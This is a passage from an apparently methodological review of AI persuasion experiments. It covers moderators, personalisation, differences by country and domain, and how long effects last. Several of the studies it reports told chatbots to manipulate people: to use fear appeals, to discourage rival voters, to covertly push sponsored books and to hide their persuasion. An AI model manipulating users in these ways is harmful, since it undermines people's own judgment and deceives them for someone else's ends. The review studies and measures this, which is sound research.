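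Opponents' larger shifts could be due entirely to their having more room to move. Suppose an AI closes a fifth of the distance between each person's rating and 100, the top of the scale. Someone who starts at 25 will rise by 15 points and someone who starts at 80 by only 4. Measuring the change in points therefore makes opponents look much easier to persuade than supporters, even though both moved the same share of the distance available to them.

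A smaller experiment in the *Nature* study avoided part of this problem by having the AI argue against people at both ends of the scale. The subject was a 2024 Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs. Compared with control groups, the AI raised support by 14.8 points among 99 strong opponents (confidence interval 6.0 to 23.7) and lowered it by 5.6 points among 209 strong supporters (2.3 to 8.9). The researchers had registered both comparisons in advance. The AI argued for or against the measure, at random, with the 193 people who held less extreme views. The difference between those two groups was 22.7 points, or about 11 in each direction if the two movements were equal. On these estimates, strong opponents moved at least as far as people in the middle, and strong supporters about half as far. Strong views therefore did not consistently predict resistance, although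 the difference between the two strong groups is only borderline significant.

The effect of confidence may also depend on whether the argument is true. Jones and colleagues found that advisors were more successful when arguing for a true answer than for a false one, but only among participants who were already very confident. A study that used only true arguments, as most debunking studies try to do, could therefore be a poor guide to how well confidence protects people against false ones.

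To distinguish these explanations, researchers can ask about position and certainty separately. They can also measure the belief twice before the conversation, using the first answer to sort people into groups and the second as the starting point for measuring change. Most of the regression to the mean will then have happened before the conversation.

### When personalisation pays

If people respond differently to the same argument, an AI might persuade more of them by choosing arguments to suit each person. This is called personalisation, or microtargeting when political campaigns do it. Large differences in how people respond make personalisation valuable only if the most persuasive message differs from person to person.

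Suppose message A moves trusting people by 12 points and untrusting people by 4, while message B moves them by 9 and 3. The effects vary a lot, but A is better for everyone, so knowing who trusts AI is no help in choosing a message. Now suppose B moves untrusting people by 7. Sending either message to everybody gives an average of 8 points if the groups are equal in size. Sending A to the trusting group and B to the untrusting group gives 9.5. In general, the gain is

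E[max(τ_A(x), τ_B(x))] − max(E[τ_A(x)], E[τ_B(x)]),

where τ_A(x) and τ_B(x) are the two messages' effects on people with characteristics x. The first term gives each kind of person their better message, and the second gives everyone the message that is better on average.

Knowledge of moderators can increase persuasion only to the extent that the effects of messages differ predictably between people. If two messages are equally good on average, and the predictable difference between their effects follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s points, giving each person the message predicted to work better adds about 0.4s points to the average effect. A standard deviation of 5 points would add 2 points. Adding 4 points would require a standard deviation of 10, which is more than the whole average effect in the *Science* experiments. A chatbot can choose among many more than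 two messages, which raises the possible gain, but it then has to predict more differences correctly.

### What personalisation has added in experiments

Some studies have found that tailoring messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, cite work by Salvi and colleagues and by Matz and colleagues in which tailoring by a language model brought significant gains. Matz and colleagues had the model adapt its messages to a person's psychological profile. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky in which AI-generated political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality, though the effect on each individual was small.

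Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage in two preregistered experiments, with 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on what teachers may discuss in schools. GPT-4 wrote a message against each participant's view. For some participants, the researchers also gave it details such as their age, religion, income, occupation, party and ideology, and told it to use them without mentioning them. The persuasive treatments mostly moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, and the personalised messages did no better than the generic ones. The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points. They can therefore rule out a doubling of the effect but not an increase of a quarter. Among studies with more muted findings on microtargeting, they also cite a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues, which used pretesting and machine learning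 to match messages to demographic groups.

The *Science* experiments were much larger and could detect a smaller gain. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no more than 1 point with any of the three methods Hackenburg and colleagues tried. The simplest method gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons. The second trained the model further on conversations that included this information and nine other details, among them age, party and trust in AI. The third used a separate model, trained on the same details, to pick the most promising of 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn. By comparison, instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

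The table compares four tests of added personal information, with gains in points on a 100-point scale.

| Experiment | Extra information given to the AI | Gain in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial rating and reasons, sometimes with nine other details | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political details | No significant difference |
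| *Nature* study, Poland | Personalised instead of non-personalised conversation | 1.6 (−2.9 to 6.0) |
| Hopkins and colleagues, first experiment | Summary of the person's values | −1.3 (−3.9 to 1.2) |

The Polish result is compatible with no gain from personalisation and with a gain that is large relative to the personalised conversation's 9.9-point effect. Removing personalisation appeared to eliminate the effect on another outcome, the likelihood of voting among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski. But that effect also fell when the researchers removed facts or made the conversation less specific. All three comparisons used the same standard group, so if that group's result was unusually high by chance, every alternative would have looked worse.

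As Akbulut and colleagues note, studies may conflict partly because they define and carry out personalisation differently. It can mean matching an advertisement to someone's personality or answering the reasons they have given for a belief. In the 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories, the AI received the participant's explanation as the opening message, so it could address the specific evidence that had convinced them. Hopkins and colleagues gave this kind of information to both of their tailored chatbots, so their result shows only that adding a summary of the person's values had no detectable further effect.

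A chatbot that starts with no information about a person can still get some from the conversation. If someone writes that they oppose a carbon target because of heating bills, the chatbot can address heating bills without data on their age or party. This could explain why a profile adds so little in a conversation. Experiments have not settled how much of a chatbot's persuasive effect comes from responding to what people write, because a chatbot that ignored their messages would also seem broken, which could itself make it less persuasive. The results also don't cover systems with access to years of private messages, which might reveal far more about a person than a short questionnaire does.

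A campaign could also use moderators to decide whom to contact. That is worthwhile when it can reach only a limited number of people, as when a canvasser can visit only thirty homes in an evening. If a chatbot can talk to everyone at little cost, leaving people out mostly reduces the campaign's total effect. In Costello and colleagues' forest model, even the least movable quarter of participants had an estimated swing of 17.5 points.

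### People the experiments miss

None of these experiments set out to study minors, people in a mental health crisis or people who rely heavily on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults who were fluent in English and passed a writing test. Costello and colleagues required a desktop or laptop computer and several attention checks, and kept only undecided people. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues used psychology students with an average age of 21.6. Screening participants makes the answers more reliable but favours people who can concentrate on a questionnaire. Someone in acute distress is less likely to take part and more likely to fail the checks.

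The finding that frequent AI users resist persuasion more is weak evidence that heavy users of companion chatbots do too. Using a chatbot every day to write emails is different from confiding in one every night. Jones and colleagues suggest that frequent use and emotional attachment might make people easier to influence, but their experiments did not test this. An ordinary survey experiment with companion users would not fully test it either, because they would be talking to an unfamiliar chatbot instead of the one they are attached to.

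Even when vulnerable people do take part, the average effect may not show that they were moved more. Suppose an AI with 10 million users moves 99 per cent of them by 5 points and the remaining 1 per cent, or 100,000 people, by 25. The average effect is 5.2 points. In an experiment with 2,000 participants and ratings with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the average effect is about 0.9, which is too large to distinguish 5.2 from a uniform effect of 5.

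If the researchers recorded who belonged to the vulnerable group, they could estimate the effect on that group separately. But the experiment would include only about 20 such people, so even if the estimate were exactly right, its confidence interval would run from roughly 7 to 43 points.

A causal forest is no better at finding such a small group. Under the splitting rule described earlier, separating the 1 per cent from everyone else scores 0.01 × 0.99 × 20², or about 4. A split into two equal halves whose effects differ by only 5 points scores 6.25, so the forest would make that split first. If each tree draws half the sample and uses half of that to estimate the effects in its leaves, those estimates will include only about five of the vulnerable people. Even if the forest ranked all 20 of them in the most movable quarter, the average effect among the 500 people in that quarter would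 be only 5.8 points. If no recorded characteristic distinguishes the vulnerable people, the forest cannot separate them from the rest.

Researchers could address this by recruiting far more of these people than a general sample would contain. With 400 participants from the vulnerable group, the standard error of the effect within it would fall to 2 points, and an effect of 25 points would be easy to detect. Researchers could find participants through clinics, schools or the companion services themselves, with consent and support suited to each group. They could not ethically try to talk someone in crisis into a harmful belief, so they would have to use harmless subjects or beneficial advice. A large effect in these experiments would be a warning sign, but a small one would be less conclusive, because a person who holds firm on recycling may not do so when a trusted companion gives advice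 about medication.

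## Differences between countries, subjects and kinds of decision

Most experiments on AI persuasion deal with politics in a single country. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United States, the United Kingdom and India).

### Policies, funds and supplements

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds then talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, and the rest read static cards. The cards and the AI both argued for one side. In all the AI conversations, the prompt gave the model the same kind of hidden goal. In half of them, it also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and in the other half it told the model not to deceive anyone or invent information.

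The policy experiments concerned real proposals, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a riskier one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one more powerful and the other with fewer known risks.

The study used four yes-or-no outcomes. People who began neutral or on the AI's side had "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the AI's end of the scale. People who began on the other side had "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. The other two outcomes were whether participants took a step that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and whether they took one that put part of their study bonus at stake.

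The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. The numbers in brackets are odds ratios relative to the cards, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Cards | AI, not told to manipulate | AI, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Strengthened view | 47 | 55 (1.39) | 56 (1.46) |
| Flipped view | 31 | 46 (1.83) | 49 (2.10) |
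| Signed petition | 34 | 39 (1.25) | 40 (1.34) |
| Donated bonus | 12 | 15 (1.25) | 15 (1.25) |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Strengthened view | 17 | 42 (3.53) | 49 (4.76) |
| Flipped view | 35 | 62 (3.05) | 65 (3.44) |
| Asked for adviser | 17 | 19 (1.16) | 20 (1.20) |
| Invested bonus | 52 | 60 (1.38) | 62 (1.52) |
| **Health** | | | |
| Strengthened view | 58 | 50 (0.73) | 59 (1.04) |
| Flipped view | 46 | 41 (0.79) | 55 (1.42) |
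| Asked for adviser | 20 | 21 (1.05) | 21 (1.07) |
| Gave up bonus for a trial | 10 | 10 (1.02) | 11 (1.16) |

The AI's advantage over the cards in influencing beliefs was largest in finance, followed by policy and then health. In health, the AI that was not told to manipulate strengthened views less often than the cards did (confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.58 to 0.93). The AI's advantage on the money outcomes followed the same order, but only the finance results were statistically significant. For the free actions, the advantage was largest in policy, and neither finance nor health showed a clear effect.

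*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another. The experiments can't really test this, because they used only one model. Researchers would have to test many models in both finance and health and see whether the most persuasive models in one were also the most persuasive in the other. Even if every model did better in finance than in health, the models could still rank in the same order in both.

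### How the cards affect the ranking

The cards were much more persuasive in some subjects than in others. After reading them, 17 per cent of eligible people strengthened their view in finance, compared with 58 per cent in health. Among those who talked to the AI with manipulative instructions, the figures were 49 per cent in finance, 56 in policy and 59 in health. The odds ratios were in the opposite order, with finance highest and health lowest.

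Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the strong health cards may partly explain the AI's poor result in health. Those cards gave reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards or the summaries of search results on the policy cards. Without a neutral condition in each subject, nobody can tell how much the AI moved people compared with no persuasion. If, for example, 15 per cent of people in finance and 20 per cent in health would have strengthened their view anyway, the manipulative AI's effect would be 34 percentage points in finance and 39 in health.

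Participants also found the AI less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on health. When it had no manipulative instructions, they rated its knowledge on a five-point scale at 2.8 in health, 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on medical subjects may have made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. If so, the low persuasion figure reflects Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour more than people's caution about their health, and a model with weaker safeguards might be more persuasive.

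The money outcomes are not equivalent either. A donation is a certain loss, whereas people in the finance experiments could invest an extra bonus in the mix of funds they had just chosen, with a chance of doubling it. Investing measures confidence in their own final choice, whichever fund the AI had promoted. The gap between the 62 per cent who invested and the 15 per cent who donated is therefore weak evidence about which subject makes people easier to persuade.

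### Outcomes by country are not effects by country

Akbulut and colleagues compared India separately with the UK and the US on all four outcomes in all three subjects, and 22 of these 24 comparisons were significant. Five of the 12 comparisons between the UK and the US in their appendix were significant. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than the others to take action but less likely to strengthen their view.

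These tests combined the people who talked to the AI with the people who read the cards, so they show that outcomes differ between countries, but not whether the AI's effect does. If Indians were already more willing to sign petitions, outcomes would differ even if the AI had the same effect everywhere.

Combining the conditions can also hide a real difference in effect. If 40 per cent of Indians sign in either condition, while 30 per cent of Britons sign with the cards and 45 per cent with the AI, the AI's effect is zero in India and 15 percentage points in Britain. But the combined rate is 40 per cent in both countries, because two thirds of participants talked to the AI.

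The appendices give results by condition with the countries combined, and by country with the conditions combined, but not the AI's effect within each country. The researchers plan to release their data, which would allow others to calculate these effects, though some comparisons would be imprecise. Overall, the AI raised petition signing by about 6 percentage points relative to the cards. With 1,024 Indian and 1,217 British participants in the policy experiments, the difference between the two countries' effects would have a standard error of about 4.3 points. A difference would have to be about 12 points, twice the average effect, to be detected with 80 per cent power. The comparison is more promising for finance, where the AI raised the share who flipped by nearly 30 points and a difference of about 20 would be detectable.

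Even a clear difference in effect might not be due to the country, because the tasks also differed. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers. British participants discussed high-speed rail, private school taxes and facial recognition. Facial recognition was the only policy used in more than one country. In India, the steady fund might gain 12 per cent in a good year, compared with 8 per cent in the UK and the US. Participants could donate a bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180, which may not feel equally valuable in the three countries.

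Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one region may not apply to another. This may well be true, but their country tests do not show that it holds for the AI's effect.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* reports an effect for each country. The table gives the swing between people assigned to opposing AIs in each vote, on a 100-point scale. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the conversation.

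| Vote | Participants | Swing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 523 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts measure on psychedelic drugs, 2024 (people without strong views) | 193 | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, see evidence that conversational AI can shape political attitudes across diverse contexts. The results support this, since the AI moved opinion in the intended direction in all four votes. The difference in size between the US and Canada is also too large to be chance, at 7.2 points with a standard error of about 1.4. But several other things changed along with the country:

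- **How settled opinions were.** Initial preference and the assigned AI together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in final preference in the US, and about 79 per cent in Canada and Poland. Most Americans probably had firm opinions of Donald Trump, who had already served a term as president.
- **The date.** The American experiment took place in 2024 and the other two elections were in 2025.
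- **The AI system.** The American system combined GPT-4o with a tool that searched the web. The Canadian experiment used GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models, and the Polish one used GPT and DeepSeek.
- **The subject of the conversation.** About half of the American conversations were about a candidate's personal qualities. The Canadian and Polish conversations were about policy.
- **The prompt.** In the US, the AI had instructions to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. In Canada and Poland, it was only told not to encourage them.

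The American swing was about 3.8 points in conversations about policy and 1.9 points in those about personal qualities, so the subject explains only a small part of the gap. The choice of model had no clear effect on the swing within Canada or Poland, but the intervals were wide enough to include differences of several points.

Changing the prompt can change the swing by about as much as the whole gap between the US and Canada. When the researchers told the AI not to use facts or evidence, the swing fell to about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. This instruction cannot explain the low American figure, because the American prompt did ask for facts.

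Nationality is not the main reason for the small swing in the presidential election, because the swing was larger among Massachusetts voters, who were also in the United States. Leaving out people with strong views explains only part of the larger swing. Even strong supporters of the measure moved by 5.6 points, compared with about 1.5 points in each direction for the presidential election, assuming the two movements were equal. People may have had less settled opinions about regulating psychedelics than about Trump and Harris. The Massachusetts prompt also included an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, but not the presidential prompt's instruction to be subtle and positive.

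The Polish results also depended on which ballot the researchers asked about. Poland holds a run-off between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority in the first round. The AI supporting Karol Nawrocki raised his share of first-round voting intentions by 6.3 percentage points relative to the opposing AI. The difference was 13.3 points when the same participants considered a run-off between Nawrocki and Rafał Trzaskowski. The AI could persuade someone who supports a third candidate to prefer Nawrocki to Trzaskowski without changing their first-round vote. Countries with different voting systems could therefore show different effects on voting intentions even if the AI changed people's opinions equally.

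### Choosing a book

Choosing a product can take a much smaller change of mind than switching political sides. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one of these about 20 per cent of the time.

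With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did, which was not significantly higher. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2 per cent did. Most of the increase therefore came from the instruction to persuade rather than from the change from a search page to a chat. Results did not differ significantly between the five models used.

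A clear "Sponsored" label and a warning reduced the figure only to 55.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasion reduced the figure more, to 40.7 per cent, perhaps because the chatbot then had to promote the books less strongly.

These choices probably mattered little to most participants. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in exchange for the book, between 61 and 70 per cent took the money, with no significant differences between conditions. When two books appeal to someone almost equally, a very small change in preference will switch their choice. An AI that adds 3 points to a book rated 58 will move it ahead of one rated 60, but the same 3 points would not change the vote of somebody who rates one candidate 40 points above the other. The jump from 22.4 to 61.2 per cent therefore doesn't show that AI changes opinions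 of books more than opinions of candidates.

AI may be most persuasive when people know little about their options. The large effects for invented funds and unfamiliar books fit this idea, as does the small effect for presidential candidates. The supplements do not fit, because they were also invented and the AI had its smallest advantage there, but the strong cards and the weak conversations may explain that result. Researchers could test the idea by giving a random half of participants much more information about the options, and time to form a view, before the conversation.

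### Sampling subjects as well as people

Each of the finance experiments used a single pair of funds, so each measured AI's effect on only one decision about money, however many people took part. The effect on choosing a pension or taking out a loan could be quite different.

To draw conclusions about a whole domain, researchers can treat the subjects as a sample, just as they treat the participants as a sample. In a random-effects model, the AI's effect on subject j is

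θⱼ = μ + uⱼ,

where μ is the average effect across all the subjects in the domain and uⱼ is the amount by which subject j differs from it. The differences have a standard deviation ω. If N participants are spread evenly over J subjects, with half of them in each condition, the standard error of the estimated μ is

√(ω²/J + 4σ²/N),

where σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings. The first term is the uncertainty that comes from using only some of the possible subjects, and the second comes from using only some of the possible people.

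Suppose ω is 4 points, σ is 20, and 3,600 people discuss three policies. The standard error is 2.4 points. Ten times as many people would reduce it only to 2.3, because there would still be three policies. Spreading the original 3,600 people over 100 policies would reduce it to 0.8.

Ignoring the variation between subjects can make a difference between domains look far more certain than it is. Suppose another 3,600 people discuss three financial decisions, and the average effect is 5 points larger than for the policies. If the analysis accounts only for the sampling of people, the standard error of this difference is 0.9 points, and the difference looks almost certain to be real. Accounting for the sampling of subjects as well raises the standard error to 3.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to the choice of subjects.

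The *Science* experiments used 707 issues, so their average depends much less on any one issue than it would with only a few. But an average will still be too high if researchers pick only issues on which they expect AI to be persuasive. They should first define the domain, for example as all the bills before a parliament in one year, and then choose issues from it at random.

When a study covers many subjects, some will have only a few dozen participants each. Partial pooling estimates all the effects together and applies the shrinkage formula given earlier to the uncertain ones. For example, if the average effect is 9 points and the true effects have a standard deviation of 3, an estimate of 17 with a standard error of 4 becomes about 12. The same method works for countries, but three countries are too few to show how much countries in general differ.

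### Using the same subjects in every country

Suppose the AI's true effects, in points, are as follows.

| | Minimum wage | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| India | 12 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 2 |

Suppose researchers test only the minimum wage in India and only facial recognition in the UK, and find a 10-point gap in persuasive effect. They may attribute all of it to the country. A factorial design, which tests every subject in every country, might show that the country accounts for 4 points and the subject for 6.

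Such a design can also show when there is no single answer. If the British effects were 14 and 2, AI would be more persuasive in the UK on the minimum wage and more persuasive in India on facial recognition. An average difference between the countries would then conceal more than it explained. With many subjects, the random-effects model can include this as a separate term:

θⱼ꜀ = μ + country꜀ + subjectⱼ + combinationⱼ꜀.

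The last term is the part of the effect specific to one subject in one country. If it varies a lot, comparing two countries on one subject is a poor guide to how they compare in general.

To compare policy issues, researchers need to assign them to participants at random. In Canada and Poland, the swing appeared to vary with the issue, but each participant had discussed the one that mattered most to them. People who chose healthcare may differ from people who chose immigration in age, politics or trust in AI, and any of these could explain the variation. Running the experiments at the same time, with the same model version, prompt and recruitment method, would remove several other explanations.

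Some subjects exist in only one country, so an exact copy of a study may not make sense elsewhere. Britain's tax rules for private schools would puzzle many people in India. Researchers can compare countries on shared subjects and study local subjects separately.

### When a rating means different things

A translated question may not measure the same thing as the original. Translators can check the wording by having a second person translate it back into the first language, and researchers can interview a few participants about how they understood it. Statistical checks require several questions on the same attitude. In a simple model, the answer to question k is

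answerₖ = νₖ + λₖ × attitude + error.

The intercept νₖ raises or lowers everyone's answers, for example because a translation sounds more polite. The loading λₖ measures how strongly the answer responds to a change in attitude. Researchers estimate both in each country and test whether each is the same across countries.

Unequal loadings are a bigger problem than unequal intercepts when comparing the effects of AI. An intercept affects the persuasion and control groups equally, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other. A loading multiplies the difference between the groups, so if it is 1 in one country and 0.7 in another, the same 10-point change in attitude appears as 10 points in the first country and 7 in the second.

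Intercepts can still distort the results when researchers count people who pass a threshold. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, someone who started at 60 had to reach 80 to count as having strengthened their view. If people in one country avoid the ends of a scale, few of them will reach 80, even if the AI changes their minds as much as anyone else's. This problem would be easier to notice if researchers also reported the average change in points.

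The language of the conversation may also contribute to differences between countries. Polish participants talked to the AI in Polish, and if a model produces better arguments in English than in Polish, its effects could differ even among people who are equally open to persuasion. Experiments that randomly assign bilingual participants to one language or the other could measure this difference.

### Carrying an estimate to another population

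Testing every AI system in every country would be expensive, so researchers may want to use an experiment in one population to predict the effect in another. This is called transporting the estimate. It requires four conditions:

- The original experiment estimated the effect correctly for its own participants.
- The AI system, the prompt, the comparison condition and the meaning of the outcome are the same in both populations.
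- Every kind of person in the target population also appears in the experiment.
- People with the same recorded characteristics have the same average effect in both populations.

Researchers can then estimate the effect for each kind of person and average these effects according to how common each kind is in the target population:

effect in target = Σₓ τ(x) × P_target(x).

Here τ(x) is the conditional average treatment effect, as before, and P_target(x) is the share of the target population with characteristics x.

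Suppose 60 per cent of an experiment's participants trust AI. The AI moves them by 12 points and the others by 4, so the average effect is 8.8 points. If only 25 per cent of people in another country trust AI, the predicted effect there is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 points.

An equivalent method is to weight each participant by

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_study(x).

Each trusting participant then counts as 0.42 of a person and each untrusting one as 1.88. This makes the estimate less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. In this example, 1,000 weighted participants give about as much precision as 660 unweighted ones. The adjustment can also change the estimate a lot, as it did for the minimum-wage advertisement in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

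Reweighting fails if the populations differ on a moderator that the experiment did not record. Suppose the effect also depends on party loyalty:

| | Not loyal to a party | Loyal to a party |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 20 | 4 |
| Do not trust AI | 8 | 0 |

Half of each group in the experiment is loyal to a party, which gives the averages of 12 and 4. In the target country, three quarters of each group is loyal, so the true averages are 8 and 2, and the true overall effect is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 points. Reweighting by trust alone still predicts 6 points. A larger experiment would only narrow the confidence interval around this wrong estimate.

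The error in the prediction is

Σₓ P_target(x) × δ(x) × [p_study(x) − p_target(x)],

where δ(x) is how much larger the effect is on people without party loyalty, and p(x) is the share of such people in each population. In the example, this is 0.25 × 16 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 8 × 0.25 = 2.5 points. Nobody can calculate the error without data on the missing moderator, but researchers can try plausible values to see how wrong the prediction might be. The formula also shows that a moderator causes no error if it is equally common in both populations, however strongly it affects persuasion.

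Researchers can test the method directly where experiments exist in both countries. They could reweight the Americans in the election experiment to match the Canadians in age, trust in AI and strength of initial preference, then compare the prediction with the Canadian swing of 10 points. A prediction close to 10 would suggest that these characteristics explain most of the gap. If the prediction stayed near the American swing of 3, something else would have to explain the gap, such as an unrecorded characteristic, the prompt or the candidates.

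Some possible moderators are the same for everyone in a country, such as the voting system or the names on the ballot. Reweighting cannot adjust for these, because an experiment in one country includes nobody who lives under a different system. Comparing countries would require many countries, since any two or three will also differ in many other ways. It is sometimes easier to randomise the feature within one country, for example by showing half the participants a ballot with two candidates and the other half a ballot with ten.

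## How long the effect of one conversation lasts

Researchers measured nearly all the effects in the previous sections within minutes of the conversation. To measure how much of an effect remains later, they use a recontact design. They randomly assign people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, ask for their opinions immediately afterwards, and invite everyone back weeks or months later to answer the same questions. Each time, they compare the two groups as originally assigned, including people who didn't change their minds at first.

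The comparison group still matters at the follow-up, because people also change for reasons unrelated to the AI. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Among the 150 people who answered surveys both one week and one month later, average distress fell between the two surveys by another 1.5 points in the chatbot group and by 2.6 points in the comparison group. The chatbot's estimated advantage therefore shrank even though its users kept improving.

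The retention ratio is the later effect divided by the immediate one:

R = D₂ / D₁.

If an AI raises support for a policy by 10 points at first and the difference between the groups is 4 points a month later, R is 0.4, or 40 per cent. Both effects should come from the people who returned, since otherwise a difference between them and the people who dropped out could look like fading. The standard error of the ratio is approximately

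(1/D₁) × √(SE₂² + R² × SE₁² − 2R × Cov(D₁, D₂)),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two effects. The covariance term appears because the same people supply both estimates.

When the immediate effect is small, estimates of how much of it lasts are very imprecise. In the American experiment in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, the swing in the share of people choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points immediately and 3.0 points after more than a month, which suggests that 97 per cent of the effect remained. The swing in the share choosing Trump fell from 2.2 points to 0.04, which suggests that only 2 per cent remained. Both follow-up estimates had a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the difference in persistence could easily be due to chance.

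Showing that an effect faded requires a direct test of the change over time. A significant effect on the first day and no significant effect later are not enough, just as separate tests of two groups cannot show that the groups differ. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) tests the change directly by estimating how much the gap between each AI condition and the neutral one changed over two weeks. Follow-ups also need far more participants than the original experiment, about 50 times as many to detect an effect a seventh of the original size.

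### Following the people who moved

Following up only the people who seemed to change their minds can make a lasting effect look as if it faded. Suppose an AI permanently raises everyone's support by exactly 10 points, and each rating after the conversation contains a random error of either +10 or −10. Half the participants will seem to have moved by 20 points and the other half not at all. If a researcher recontacts only the first half, their average gain will seem to fall from 20 points to 10, because their first errors were all +10 and their new errors cancel out.

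The supplement to the election study uses individual changes in a different way. With t₀, t₁ and t₂ as a person's ratings before the conversation, just after it and at the follow-up, the researchers fitted

t₂ − t₀ = b₀ + b₁(t₁ − t₀) + b₂t₀ + error.

They interpret b₁ as the fraction of the immediate change that remains, from 0 if all of it has faded to 1 if none has. They argue that people whose views did not change at first only add noise to a comparison of the original groups.

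Simulations supported this method. They covered 400 combinations of sample size, average effect, variation in the effect and true retention, each run 1,000 times. The average estimate of retention, b₁, matched the true retention in every combination. It was statistically significant in 85 per cent of them, whereas the comparison of the original groups at follow-up was significant in 41 per cent.

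In these simulations, however, the AI causes every change between the first two ratings. Real ratings also change through mood and careless answers. Suppose the AI has no effect, nobody's real opinion changes, and any two ratings correlate at r across participants. The first and second ratings are then equally good clues to the third, so the regression gives them equal weight:

b₁ = r / (1 + r).

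If r is 0.8, b₁ will be 0.44 even with t₀ in the equation, and the researchers will conclude that 44 per cent of the effect lasted when there was no effect at all.

For candidate preference, the study's estimate of b₁ was 0.34, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.44. This is not by itself evidence that the AI's influence lasted. The researchers also multiplied b₁ by the immediate effect in a mediation model, which gave a lasting effect of 0.8 points, but this figure has the same weakness. They acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, and argue that outside influences are unlikely to explain the result because the first two ratings were only about eight minutes apart. That argument does not address random error in the ratings. Comparing the original groups avoids the problem, and gave a remaining effect of 26 per cent of the initial effect, which was not distinguishable from zero.

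### When people do not come back

Comparing the original groups is reliable only if drop-out does not make them different. Suppose half of each group supports a policy and rates it 70, and the other half opposes it and rates it 30. After a month, the AI's effect has disappeared. Everyone in the neutral group returns, and their average is 50. In the persuasion group, all the supporters return, but half the opponents ignore the invitation because they disliked being argued with. Those who return average about 57, so the AI appears to have a lasting effect of about 7 points.

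Reweighting corrects this by counting each returning opponent twice, which brings the average back to 50. More generally, researchers use each person's recorded characteristics and group to estimate their probability of returning, then weight each person who returns by one divided by that probability. This works only if, among people with the same characteristics, those who return and those who don't have the same average opinions.

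*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) shows how uneven drop-out can be. Two months after the experiment, 11.2 per cent of the people who had discussed their misconceptions with an AI had dropped out, compared with 20.0 per cent of those who had a neutral AI conversation and 8.0 per cent of those who read a textbook passage. The people who dropped out and the people who stayed had started with similarly strong beliefs (p = 0.57). This is only partly reassuring, since some people may have left because of how they reacted to the conversation, and comparing starting beliefs cannot detect that.

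Researchers can instead calculate how much drop-out could have biased the result. At these rates, 111 of 125 people returned in the misconception group and 100 of 125 in the neutral group, a difference of 11. To compute Lee bounds, researchers remove the 11 highest follow-up ratings from the misconception group and recalculate the effect, then repeat the calculation with the 11 lowest removed instead. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20, removing either set shifts the group's average by about 4 points, so an observed effect of 10 points becomes a range from 6 to 14. The method assumes that assignment changed people's willingness to return in only one direction. If the conversation about misconceptions brought some people back and drove others away, the true effect could lie outside the range.

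A simpler check is to assume that everyone who dropped out went back to their original opinion. This is cautious but not the worst case, because some of them may have ended up further from the AI's position than they started.

### From one week to two months

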